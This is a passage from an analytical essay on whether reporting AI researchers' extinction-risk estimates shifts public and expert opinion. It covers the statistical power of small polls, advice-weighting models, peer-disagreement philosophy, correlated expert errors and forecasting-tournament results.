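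With two equal arms, each needs about 15.7 / d² people. (The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power target.) Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. The climate message's effect on worry was about 0.05, so detecting a similar effect for AI would require 15.7 / 0.0025, or about 6,300 people in each arm.

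By the same formula, a test with 45 people per arm, as in the AI Impacts poll, can reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.59 or larger. With 25 per arm, as in Wilson's pilot, the minimum is 0.79. Few people would expect a couple of sentences about expert opinion to have even a medium effect (d = 0.5).

Measuring people before and after a message makes a test more sensitive. One person may think the chance of extinction is 1% and another 60%, and these large differences can hide a small effect of the message if a researcher compares only final answers. Subtracting each person's first answer removes most of them. This helps more when the correlation, r, between first and second answers is higher. The standard deviation of the changes is √(2(1 − r)) times that of the answers, so the number of people needed is multiplied by 2(1 − r).

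If r, the correlation between people's first and second answers, is 0.9, the standard deviation of the changes is about 45% of that of the answers, and the test needs a fifth as many people. The correlation for worry seems to have been about 0.9 in the American climate replication, so about 1,300 people per arm would be enough. If r is only 0.5, subtracting the first answer doesn't reduce the number of people needed. The table shows the smallest d that a comparison of two arms could detect with 80% power.

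| People per arm | Final answers only | Before and after, r = 0.8 | Before and after, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (Wilson) | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 45 (AI Impacts) | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 610 (Menon and Zhang, if the arms were equal) | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 1,300 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 6,300 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Wilson didn't measure people's views before the reading, so only the first column strictly applies to that pilot, although Wilson tried to get the same information by asking people how they had changed. The AI Impacts poll did measure people twice. Since 65% of them repeated their first answer, the correlation between the two answers may have been high. But a few large changes, like the one from 26% to 0%, would lower it, and so would sliders that people can't set to the same point twice.

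Even with a correlation of 0.9, AI Impacts could reliably have detected a difference between the expert message and the music text only if d was at least 0.26. That is six or seven percentage points if participants' estimates varied about as much as the AI researchers' did, with a standard deviation of roughly 25 points. The average rise across the ten arguments was 1.3 points, or a d of about 0.05. The climate message's effect on worry was about the same size, but it was measured against a control arm, unlike the AI Impacts rise.

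Under the same assumptions, the expert message's last place means little. Suppose that all eleven texts raised estimates by exactly 1.3 points. With 45 people per text, the lowest-scoring text would still, on average, score about 2.6 points below the rest by chance, so it would appear to lower people's estimates by a point or so. Any of the texts could have come last this way. Pooling the ten arguments doesn't solve the problem either, because only about 45 people read the control text they would be compared with.

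Small studies also mislead when they find an effect. With 45 people per arm and only their final answers compared, a difference must reach a d of about 0.41 to be significant. If the true effect were 0.05, any significant result would overstate it at least eightfold. A campaigner who ran a dozen small tests and kept the message with the best result would probably be choosing one that did well by chance.

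Menon and Zhang found no change in policy views, and their experiment was large enough to make a moderate effect unlikely. If its arms were equal and it compared only final answers, pooling the three messages would let it detect a d of about 0.13. They would probably have missed an effect as small as the climate message's on support for action, which was 0.05 or less.

A large enough test of an AI consensus cue would not be very expensive. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 people on Prolific, or about $1.57 each. At that rate, recruiting 1,300 people for each of two arms would cost about $4,100, and recruiting 6,300 for each would cost about $19,800. A longer questionnaire, a second round of questions a week later, or extra arms to compare the 5% median with the 2023 statement would add to the cost.

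## How the reported number meets what the reader already believes

Most people guess that fewer than 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, so the true figure pushes them towards concern. But many Americans already put the chance of extinction from AI above 5%, the median estimate among AI researchers. If they treat that median as a correction, they should lower their own estimates, which is the opposite of what a campaigner citing it wants.

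In AI Impacts' poll, participants' first estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, both well above the 5% in the message about expert opinion. A commenter on AI Impacts' account of the poll suggested that this gap is why the message came last. The commenter guessed that people state higher numbers than they really believe, then move towards the experts' number when they see it.

### What people believe beforehand

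The June 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities still gives the most detailed figures on the public's extinction estimates. The most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. At least half of the public therefore gave an estimate about three times the researchers' median of 5% or higher, though 13% saw no chance at all. The gap would probably be wider on identical questions, because the poll asked only about extinction by 2100, while the researchers' figure has no deadline and includes severe disempowerment.

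People may not mean these percentages very seriously. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities had asked adults to choose a phrase instead, and 66% called extinction from AI "not at all likely". That question covered only the next ten years, which must explain some of the difference. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes the same problem in another set of surveys, where many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they didn't see AI as an existential risk.

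Newer polls suggest that the public's estimates of the risk have risen since 2023, though they don't report those estimates as percentages. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September poll of 2,064 US adults for Politico, in which 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. These words are hard to turn into probabilities. "Almost certain" must mean far more than 5%, but someone who chose "significant" might have had a figure near 5% in mind, since AI Impacts' message describes 5% as "substantial".

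The Existential Risk Observatory asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, without asking for numerical estimates. The share who mentioned AI rose from 12% in April 2023 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026, in samples of about 300. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives has stayed at about 45%. If estimates have risen along with awareness and concern, a report of 5% would lower more people's estimates now than it would have in 2023.

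### Averaging two numbers

Psychologists who study how people take advice often use a simple model:

new estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × reported estimate

Here w, the weight on advice, is how far a person moves from their own estimate toward the reported one, as a fraction of the distance between the two. A person keeps their own estimate if w is 0, moves halfway to the reported one if w is 0.5, and adopts it if w is 1.

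In a typical experiment, participants answer a factual question, see another person's answer, and then answer again. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) asked about the dates of historical events and found that people gave their own answers more weight than the adviser's. In this research, the adviser's answer commonly gets an average weight of around 0.3. *Strategies for Revising Judgment* (Soll and Larrick, 2009) showed that such an average can come from very different reactions, since many people keep their first answer exactly while others move halfway or further toward the adviser's. Reactions in the AI Impacts poll may have been similarly mixed, since 65% of its participants gave the same estimate twice.

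A w of 0.3 is only a rough guess for AI, because no researcher knows the chance of extinction, whereas somebody else may know the date of a battle. Trust also affects w. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing and would presumably give them little weight. But as long as w is between 0 and 1, it affects only how far readers move. Those who start above the reported number move down, and those who start below it move up.

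The table applies the formula with w = 0.3 to starting points from the 2023 poll. The reported numbers are the researchers' median, their mean, Elon Musk's estimate of about 20% (listed by Scribner), and Geoffrey Irving's estimate of about 50%.

| Starting estimate | After a report of 5% | After 16.2% | After 20% | After 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (13% of adults) | 1.5% | 4.9% | 6% | 15% |
| 1% (most common answer) | 2.2% | 5.6% | 6.7% | 15.7% |
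| 15% (median) | 12% | 15.4% | 16.5% | 25.5% |
| 26% (mean) | 19.7% | 23.1% | 24.2% | 33.2% |

For the median person and the 5% report, the sum is 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 12. The last row shows how the public's average would change if everyone had the same w. A report of 5% would lower it by 6.3 points, even though people who started at 0% or 1% would raise their estimates.

The average changes by w × (reported estimate − average starting estimate), so a report can raise it only if the reported number is higher than the audience's own average. Few of the numbers that campaigners cite are that high. The researchers' mean is too low, as are Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% and Dario Amodei's 10–25%. Musk's 20% would raise the estimates of more than half the public but still lower the average, because people who start above 20% are, on average, much further from it than people who start below. Whether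 the message appears to work therefore depends on whether the experimenter counts how many people moved up or compares averages.

Much higher numbers would probably move readers less than the formula predicts. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, which at the same w would take a reader from 1% to almost 31%. Few readers would give such an extreme claim the same weight. Similarly, someone who starts at 90% may dismiss a report of 5%, in which case the average would fall less than the table suggests.

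Percentages may also be the wrong scale, since a move from 1% to 2% doubles the risk and a move from 50% to 51% hardly changes it. Statisticians often use log-odds instead, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability. On this scale 1% is −4.60, 5% is −2.94 and 15% is −1.73. A reader who starts at 1% moves to 0.7 × (−4.60) + 0.3 × (−2.94) = −4.10, or about 1.6%, and one who starts at 15% moves to about 10.9%. Both readers still move in the same direction as before, because a weighted average lies between the two numbers it combines on either scale. But a probability of exactly zero has no finite log-odds, so in this version of the model no report could move the 13% who see no chance at all.

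### Whether this happened in the AI Impacts poll

AI Impacts' participants started at an average of 24%, so a w of 0.3 implies a fall of 5.7 points. If most people ignored the message and the average w was only 0.1, the fall would be 1.9 points, which is more than enough to cancel the 1.3-point average rise that the ten arguments produced. The explanation is plausible even if people paid the experts little attention, but in a poll this small, chance could easily have the same effect.

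A better test would use individual answers. If averaging explains the result, readers of the expert message who started below 5% should have moved up and those who started above it should have moved down. AI Impacts has published the data, but nobody seems to have reported this comparison.

Even if the pattern is there, it could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low answers to be followed by more ordinary ones. Some people who say 60% are carelessly answering higher than they usually would, and their next answer will probably be lower whatever they read in between. Suppose the correlation between first and second answers is 0.9 and the average stays at 24%. People who first say 60% will average 24 + 0.9 × (60 − 24) = 56.4% the second time. The advice formula gives the same result if w is 0.1 and the audience's average replaces the experts' number.

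The two explanations imply opposite changes for people who start between 5% and 24%. Regression would move someone at 15% up towards 24%, to about 15.9%, while the expert message would move them down towards 5%. It would also help to compare readers of the expert message who started at 15% with people who started there but read one of the other texts. AI Impacts assigned the texts at random, so regression should be about equally strong in every group, and a larger fall among readers of the expert message would suggest that the message had an effect.

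The answer format makes this harder to check. One of the buttons covered everything from 5% to 25%, so a participant who moved from 15% to 12% would have pressed the same button twice. AI Impacts was surprised that people changed their answers about as often with buttons as with a text box. Small adjustments would rarely cross from one button to the next, so many of the changes recorded with buttons were probably large jumps or guesses rather than the modest moves in the model. Sliders register small moves but also add accidental ones, so typed numbers are the best of the three formats.

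The expert message should also have worked better among people who used buttons than among those who used sliders or text boxes, because button users gave lower initial estimates and so more of them probably had room to move up to 5%. The existing data can't settle this, since perhaps 15 people per format read the message, but a larger study could vary the format deliberately.

Evidence from a live audience is mixed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* followed 89 people through a talk and discussion with Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a title that amounts to an estimate close to 100%. The audience's average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, about an eighth of the way toward 100%, which fits the model. But the model also predicts that people with low starting estimates would be the likeliest to change their answers, because they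 had the furthest to move, and starting estimates did not significantly predict who shifted.

This is weak evidence against averaging because the audience was small, chose to attend, and answered in broad ranges. The result may also reflect a difference between arguments and numbers. The audience heard arguments, which can raise someone's estimate from 50% to 60% as easily as from 5% to 10%, while a figure of 5% reported without arguments gives a reader no reason to go above 5%.

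### Why a lower estimate may not mean less worry

The averaging explanation seems to conflict with Wilson's pilot, which also cited the 5% figure. Of the 25 participants who read the expert text, 80% said they were more concerned, 20% reported no change and nobody reported being less concerned. If the 5% figure reassures people whose own estimate is higher, some of these participants should have become less concerned.

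The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two people in 100 said they were less concerned across all four of Wilson's texts, and nobody did after the story about gradual loss of control either. If every reader had a 2% chance of choosing that answer, a group of 25 would produce a zero about 60% of the time. The result doesn't rule out a small minority who were reassured, since a true share as high as 11% would still produce a zero about one time in twenty. Wilson's lopsided answer scale also made reassurance harder to report.

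In the text, Wilson also presented the 5% as a minimum, which doesn't contradict a reader who believes the risk is 15%. Readers also learned that the existential-risk researcher Toby Ord ranks AI above nuclear war, engineered pandemics and climate change as a likely cause of extinction, and that researchers' forecast for when AI could surpass people at every task had moved 13 years closer in one year. Either fact could worry a reader who found the 5% reassuring.

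Perhaps the most important difference is that Wilson asked about concern and AI Impacts asked for a probability. Concern and probability estimates can move in opposite directions. Someone who says 15% may have thought about the question for ten seconds and not really believe their answer. If they then learn that thousands of researchers answered the question and that the median answer was 5%, they may lower their number and still take the danger more seriously, since few people would board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing. The reported number may also teach readers how to use the scale. Someone who typed 30% to mean "a worrying possibility" now knows that experts would write 5% for that, and can lower their answer even though their view is the same.

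No experiment seems to have tested how a reported number interacts with what readers already believe, but there is good evidence that people's extinction estimates have little to do with their priorities. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters polled in May and June thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, hardly more than the 6% among all voters.

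Ranking an issue in the top two is a demanding test of concern, because a frightened voter may still put the cost of living first. When Quinnipiac University pollsters asked directly in September, 73% of Americans said they were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Still, the poll of voters gives campaigners reason to care less about whether a message raises or lowers extinction estimates. If people can think extinction likely and do nothing about it, a change of a few percentage points may not matter much.

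Some readers may take "a 5% chance of extinction" to mean a 95% chance that everything will be fine, and feel relieved. Wilson's results give no sign of this, but they can't rule it out for a message that reports only the 5% figure. To find out, a researcher would have to ask the same people for both a probability and a rating of concern, before and after they read the message.

### Wordings that avoid the problem

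A campaigner can avoid lowering people's estimates toward 5% by using a different form of cue. The averaging model helps predict each form's effect, though nobody seems to have compared the forms on the same audience.

A floor, such as "Most researchers see at least a 5% chance", gives readers whose estimates are below 5% a reason to raise them and gives readers above 5% no reason to lower theirs. That protects the message from backfiring, but the gain would be small. With a w of 0.3, no estimate below 5% would rise by more than 1.5 points, and in 2023 fewer than half of Americans gave estimates below 5%, so the public's average would rise by less than 0.75 points. Some readers will also forget "at least" and remember only the 5%, and for them the floor would work like the median.

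"Nearly half of AI researchers put the chance at 10% or more" reports a share who agree, so it is the closest to the climate message. Readers can compare it with their own guess about how many researchers are worried, and the model still applies, but to that guess. Someone who thought only a tenth of researchers were this worried should raise their perceived consensus, while someone who thought nearly all of them were should lower it. We can't say which reaction would be more common without a survey of the public's guesses. If AI resembles climate change in this respect, either change would have little effect on the reader's own worry.

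The fair message described earlier gives a range, with a middle answer of 5% and a quarter of researchers at 20% or more. It should lower readers' estimates less than the median alone would. A reader at 15% can see that many researchers agree with them and has little reason to change. Readers above 20% would probably still lower their estimates a little. This wording would be the least likely to change anyone's mind by accident, but it may not change many minds.

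Wilson's sentence about Toby Ord ranks AI above other dangers but gives no probability, so it can't pull a reader towards one. Its effect should depend on how the reader already sees those other dangers. A reader who considers nuclear war quite likely would have to put AI higher still, while one who thinks all such catastrophes are remote could accept the ranking and stay unworried. The sentence also reports only one expert's view, so it doesn't show whether experts agree.

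The signed 2023 statement calls for making the risk a priority but gives no probability either. At the Harvard event, 93% of the audience agreed with the statement before the talk, although 43% put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment below 40%. The statement should therefore have little direct effect on readers' extinction estimates. It is more likely to change how much attention they think the risk deserves, especially if the signatories impress them. Its mention of nuclear war could still lead readers to compare probabilities. Scribner quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun making such a comparison when he called doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

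Agreement with the statement also has limited room to rise. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, which the Harvard study cites, 70% already agreed with it. A year later, only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed, so the statement might have more room to persuade students than voters.

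## Whether experts move when told what their own colleagues think

Campaigners have good reason to want to persuade AI researchers, because researchers choose what to work on and every consensus cue aimed at the public depends on their signatures and survey answers. But a researcher who hears that the median extinction estimate is 5% belongs to the group that produced the estimate, and may have answered the survey. It isn't obvious that a report of their own field's opinion should persuade researchers, or that it does.

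Some people think expert opinion about AI is evidence for outsiders, but that an expert who relies on it has stopped doing the job. In the same way, a patient who can't read a scan is wise to ask what most radiologists think of it, but a radiologist should look at the scan. Experts' opinions don't make AI dangerous, so something else must have worried the experts in the first place. A researcher who wants to make AI safer also needs to know how the danger would arise, which a percentage doesn't explain.

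The opposing view is that colleagues' opinions can help experts catch their own mistakes. A radiologist who sees a tumour where four equally good colleagues see none has probably misread the scan, and should suspect this even before looking again. If AI researchers can also misjudge evidence, their colleagues' views are a check on their own.

### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers began to study this question rigorously only in the 21st century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They usually consider two "epistemic peers", people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. David Christensen's best-known example is a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split the bill equally and calculate what each owes. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident in their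 answers, because neither has any reason to think the other is more likely to have made a mistake.

Adam Elga defends a similar rule, that a person should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as their own. He argues that if people were entitled to favour their own answer whenever they disagreed with a peer, then after enough disagreements they could conclude that they were the better judge without ever checking who was right, which would be absurd.

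Kelly (2006) argues for the other side, which holds that a person who has judged the evidence correctly can stand firm. Thomas Kelly's argument separates three claims, which for AI would be roughly these:

1. AI could well cause human extinction.
2. The available evidence supports that conclusion.
3. A competent colleague has drawn that conclusion from the evidence.

Kelly accepts that the colleague's belief is a reason to think the evidence is good, but denies that it is a further reason to think AI could cause extinction. A researcher who has already weighed the evidence would count it twice if they added the colleague's belief.

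This seems right for someone who is sure they have weighed the evidence well, but for anyone less sure, a reason to think the evidence is good is also, indirectly, a reason to accept the conclusion it supports. Few people can be confident that they have correctly weighed the evidence about human extinction, and a researcher answering partway through a 16-minute survey can't be.

A specialist in AI safety has a better excuse for ignoring the median, because the typical respondent isn't a peer. Most of the experts in Field's survey barely knew one of the central arguments. Elga makes a similar allowance for subjects such as abortion, where people who disagree on the main question usually disagree on many related ones too, and so have grounds to doubt each other's judgment generally. But most AI researchers can't use this excuse, because they haven't specialised in the question either.

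Some philosophers of science defend stubbornness on practical grounds. If every scientist adopted the average opinion, nobody would work on unpopular ideas, and some of those turn out to be correct. That is a good reason to keep pursuing an unpopular idea, though it doesn't make the idea more likely to be true.

### "I am already counted"

A researcher who took part in the AI Impacts survey would give their own answer extra weight by moving towards the median, which already includes it. The effect is trivial, because each person is only one of 2,778 respondents, or about 0.04%. Even on the headline question, which 1,321 people answered, someone who said 50% raised the mean by less than 0.03 percentage points. Most AI researchers didn't answer the survey, so this doesn't apply to them.

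A more serious problem is that the respondents have read many of the same papers, learned from the same teachers and followed the same news. If those sources mislead them, they will all err in the same direction, and a larger survey won't help. Statisticians describe this with the correlation r between two people's errors. When N people's errors are equally large and equally correlated, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent opinions:

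N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average tends to fall from the truth. If each person's error has variance V, the average of n independent opinions has variance V/n, and the average of N correlated opinions has variance V(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula. For N = 2,778 and r = 0.3, n is 2,778 / 834.1, or about 3.3.

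| Correlation between errors (r) | 10 people | 100 people | 2,778 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With a correlation r of 0.3, the whole survey is worth little more than three independent respondents, and adding respondents could not raise that number above 1/0.3, or 3.33. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice, makes 2,778 opinions equivalent to about 97 independent ones.

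Nobody knows the value of r for extinction, because measuring it would require knowing the right answer. The 0.3 is only an illustration, but not an extreme one. Respondents' answers to the headline question had a standard deviation of about 24 points. That spread reflects only the errors that differ between people, since an error they all share moves every answer equally. For r to be 0.3, the shared error would typically have to be about 24 × √(0.3/0.7), or 16 points. A survey can therefore measure researchers' average opinion to within a point or so even when that average is far from the truth.

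In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events, predicted how well AI models would do on several tests. The models did much better than most expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI experts had given the results on three of the tests probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, and superforecasters 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Asking more people of the same kind wouldn't have corrected this shared error. Yet across the tournament's resolved questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, so pooling still helped.

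Even if experts' errors are correlated, a typical researcher still has reason to take the survey seriously, because that researcher has read the same papers and probably makes the same mistakes. The shared error makes both the group's answer and the researcher's own less reliable, and the researcher's is still only one answer among thousands. If everyone is equally competent, the best estimate remains close to the group average, but it warrants much less confidence than it would if the errors were independent.

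A researcher with independent information has more reason to keep their own view. If their errors are as large as anyone else's but unrelated to the group's, their opinion counts as 1 and the group's as 3.3, so the right weight on advice (how far they should move towards the group) is 3.3/4.3, or 0.77. If long study has also halved their typical error, its variance falls to a quarter, so their opinion counts as 4 and the right weight falls to 0.45. The average weight that people give to advice in experiments, around 0.3, would be right only for someone whose errors were about a third of the usual size. By this reckoning, a few specialists can reasonably give the survey little weight, but many more researchers probably believe they are among those few.

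### How well researchers know their own field

Researchers who already know what their colleagues think learn nothing from a consensus cue, so it can change the views only of those who have misjudged their field. Its effect therefore depends on how many researchers misjudge their colleagues' views, and in which direction.

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. From May to June 2022, they asked researchers whether they agreed with a series of contested statements, then what percentage of active researchers in the field would agree. The results cover 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years.

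| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| Text-only tests can measure how well a model understands language | 36% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |
| Authors' anonymity during peer review is worth restricting early publication for | 63% | 51% |
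| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |

The 30-point error about scaling was the largest in the survey. Researchers thought their field was evenly divided over whether bigger models would be enough, but only about one in six believed they would be. Michael and colleagues suggest that enthusiastic public discussion of scaling didn't reflect what most researchers thought.

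However, the average guesses in the table are all close to 50%, which is also what people would produce by guessing at random. Random guessers would look well informed about evenly split questions and badly wrong about lopsided ones. This matters for two findings on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. In the survey, 58% agreed that AGI should be a significant concern for NLP researchers, and 57% agreed that recent work had brought it closer. Respondents guessed both figures about right, and Michael and colleagues conclude that the field knows AGI is controversial. That may be true, but random guesses would also have averaged about right on these two questions.

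Random guessing can't explain some of the errors. About half the respondents thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary to solve some important problems, but their average guess of that share was at least 12 points too low. People had evidently noticed that the field was moving away from linguistics and assumed that their colleagues approved.

Researchers also had little idea how good their guesses were. The 5% who were completely confident had the largest average error, at 20.9 points, compared with 18.5 for those who were slightly confident. Researchers who are sure they know what the field thinks may therefore need a survey as much as anyone else.

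Only about 5% of those eligible responded, and 37% of respondents had found the survey through Twitter. Americans were heavily overrepresented. Respondents were guessing the views of the whole field, so an accurate guess could look wrong if the people who answered were unrepresentative of it. That could explain a few points of error but is unlikely to explain 30.

A newer survey, *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), asked experts to guess their own group's median estimate of the chance that "digital minds", computer systems with subjective experience, will exist by 2040. Specialists in AI research and policy guessed 32% on average, but their actual median was 50%. Experts in philosophy, science and social science guessed 33.2%, close to their actual median of 35%. The AI specialists had underestimated how seriously their own group took a rather outlandish possibility. If they also underestimate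 how likely their colleagues think extinction is, a cue that corrected the mistake would push them towards concern.

People who are already very worried seem to make the opposite mistake. Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament predicted one another's forecasts as well as making their own. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. These participants would learn from an accurate report of their colleagues' views that they were more isolated than they thought.

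According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the people who best predicted others' views also gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. Predicting others well may be a sign of good judgment about risk. Another possible explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. If most participants gave low estimates, anyone else with a low estimate would predict them well without special insight.

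Nobody seems to have asked a large sample of AI researchers to guess their field's median extinction estimate, so we can't yet say whether telling them it is 5% would mostly raise or mostly lower their guesses.

Correcting such a belief could matter even if a researcher's own view of AI stays the same. Michael and colleagues give the example of an early-career researcher who avoids a topic they consider important because they expect colleagues to dismiss it. If many researchers privately worry about AI and each thinks the others don't, a survey showing otherwise could make them more willing to say so or to work on the problem. The 2023 statement was partly meant to have this effect. A test that measured only extinction estimates would miss this change in willingness.

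### Economists and famous names

The best experiment on whether experts respond to authority comes from economics. In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) recruited 2,425 economists in 19 countries, about 92% of them academics with doctorates. Each rated how far they agreed with the same 15 statements on topics such as globalisation, fairness and intellectual property. Each statement was randomly shown with the name of a mainstream economist, the name of someone further from the mainstream, or no name.

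Replacing the mainstream name attached to a statement with a less mainstream one lowered economists' agreement by 0.22 standard deviations, and removing the name lowered it by 0.35 standard deviations. Agreement fell for all 15 statements when the name was removed and for 12 when it was replaced.

The economists wouldn't have predicted this. At the end, 82% said that people should judge a statement only by its content, and 18% said by content and author together, but their own answers depended partly on which author was named. AI researchers who say that a survey of their colleagues would make no difference to them may be just as mistaken.

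Training doesn't seem to remove this bias. Javdani and Chang repeated the experiment with 2,735 economics students in 10 countries. The research institute IZA reports that PhD students, the closest to becoming professional economists, were the most biased by the source, despite claiming to be independent.

Javdani and Chang interpret their results as bias towards mainstream ideas and authority, but some of the effect could have a more reasonable explanation. A name can clarify a vague statement, since a sentence about markets and fairness suggests different things coming from a free-market economist than from a Marxist. A respected name is also some evidence that the author knew what they were talking about.

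The experiment's main limitation as evidence on consensus cues is that it tested individuals' names. An economist who defers to a Nobel laureate might be unmoved by hearing that 47% of economists agree. The experiment is more relevant to signed statements than to survey results, because the 2023 statement similarly puts Geoffrey Hinton's name beside a sentence. The economists also rated other people's sentences only once, so the results don't show that anyone changed an existing belief. Gallegos and colleagues, who did measure opinions before and after, found that an anonymous expert byline made little difference to the public.

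### Four months among people who disagreed

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest mentioned above, gave experts much more exposure to others' opinions than any cue could. From June to October, the Forecasting Research Institute had superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats estimate the chances of disasters. They answered privately, then discussed the questions in online teams and could revise their estimates. The organisers paid bonuses for comments that teammates found useful.

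Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave the results for AI in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

| Group | First median for extinction from AI by 2100 | Final median |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |

Karger and colleagues conclude that neither side materially moved the other. That fits the superforecasters, whose median moved slightly further from the experts', but it is less obviously true of the AI experts, whose median halved. The experts moved 55% of the way towards the superforecasters' first answer in percentage points, or 29% in log-odds, and the latter is almost exactly the weight people usually give to advice.

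There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. Karger points out that news during those months could have reassured people about AI, and that participants who talk to one another aren't statistically independent. A reader of the announcement noted that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, so some of the fall could be due to which experts stayed. The experts' final median was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

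If the experts did respond to what others thought, they became less concerned. Campaigners who want AI researchers to give more weight to other people's estimates could therefore end up reducing concern, because some of those people think the danger is negligible.

Karger also describes an exchange that resembles a small test of a cue. An expert based a forecast on the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. A superforecaster replied that these were "one random philosopher's beliefs" and not evidence, and the two made no progress. On other questions, people changed their forecasts when a teammate pointed out a fact they had forgotten. These are anecdotes, but they fit the view that people who consider themselves good judges want reasons.

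The organisers had wondered whether people disagreed only because they hadn't engaged with each other properly, so a follow-up project brought together 22 people from two sides, a group who put the risk at about 25% and sceptics who put it at about 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject and came to understand one another's arguments, but barely converged. Learning whether the most informative event the organisers asked about had happened by 2030 would, on average, have closed the 25-point gap by only about one point.

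The two groups agreed more than those numbers suggest. Both put the chance of very powerful AI by 2100 at around 90%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction or another terrible outcome, such as the death of half of humanity, within the next thousand years. Much of their dispute was about timing, so an expert who hears only that the sceptics put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.1% could badly misread what they believe.

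The tournament has two main faults as a test of consensus cues. Participants saw arguments along with numbers, so their effects can't be separated, and every participant joined the discussion, so there was no control arm. The AI experts also heard mostly from superforecasters and specialists in other fields, whose opinions they might discount more readily than those of fellow AI researchers. Finally, the background material listed earlier estimates, several of them 5%, and some participants may have adjusted to those before giving the "private" answers that the analysis treats as their starting point.

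Delphi studies share these faults, though they more closely resemble a consensus cue because experts see a summary of their own panel's answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 Delphi studies on AI from 2014 to 2024. Delphi studies normally give every participant the same feedback, so they can show that experts' answers changed but not that the feedback caused the change.

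### A talk and 97 interviews

After Nate Soares, a co-author of the study, spoke at the Harvard event in March 2026, the organisers asked audience members how much they had already known about the subject. Those who had known less tended to change their views more, which on its face suggests that experts resist persuasion.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
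|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. If each had shared the whole audience's one-in-three chance of moving up, there would be only about a 2% chance that none of them did. But people who knew "a great deal" had just a 22% chance of moving up, and at that rate the chance of seeing no increases among ten experts is about 8%. The experts were less persuadable than newcomers, but they may have been no different from other well-read people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* treats the two decreases as weak evidence (p = 0.25).

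Estimates before the talk were similar at every level of familiarity, so a high starting point doesn't explain why the experts didn't move. They may have already heard the arguments. The same would apply to a consensus cue, because someone immersed in the subject has probably seen the 5% figure. However, the question about familiarity came only after the talk, so people who had just changed their minds might have been more inclined to say that they had known little. The audience also heard an hour of argument and discussion, with no report of what AI researchers believe.

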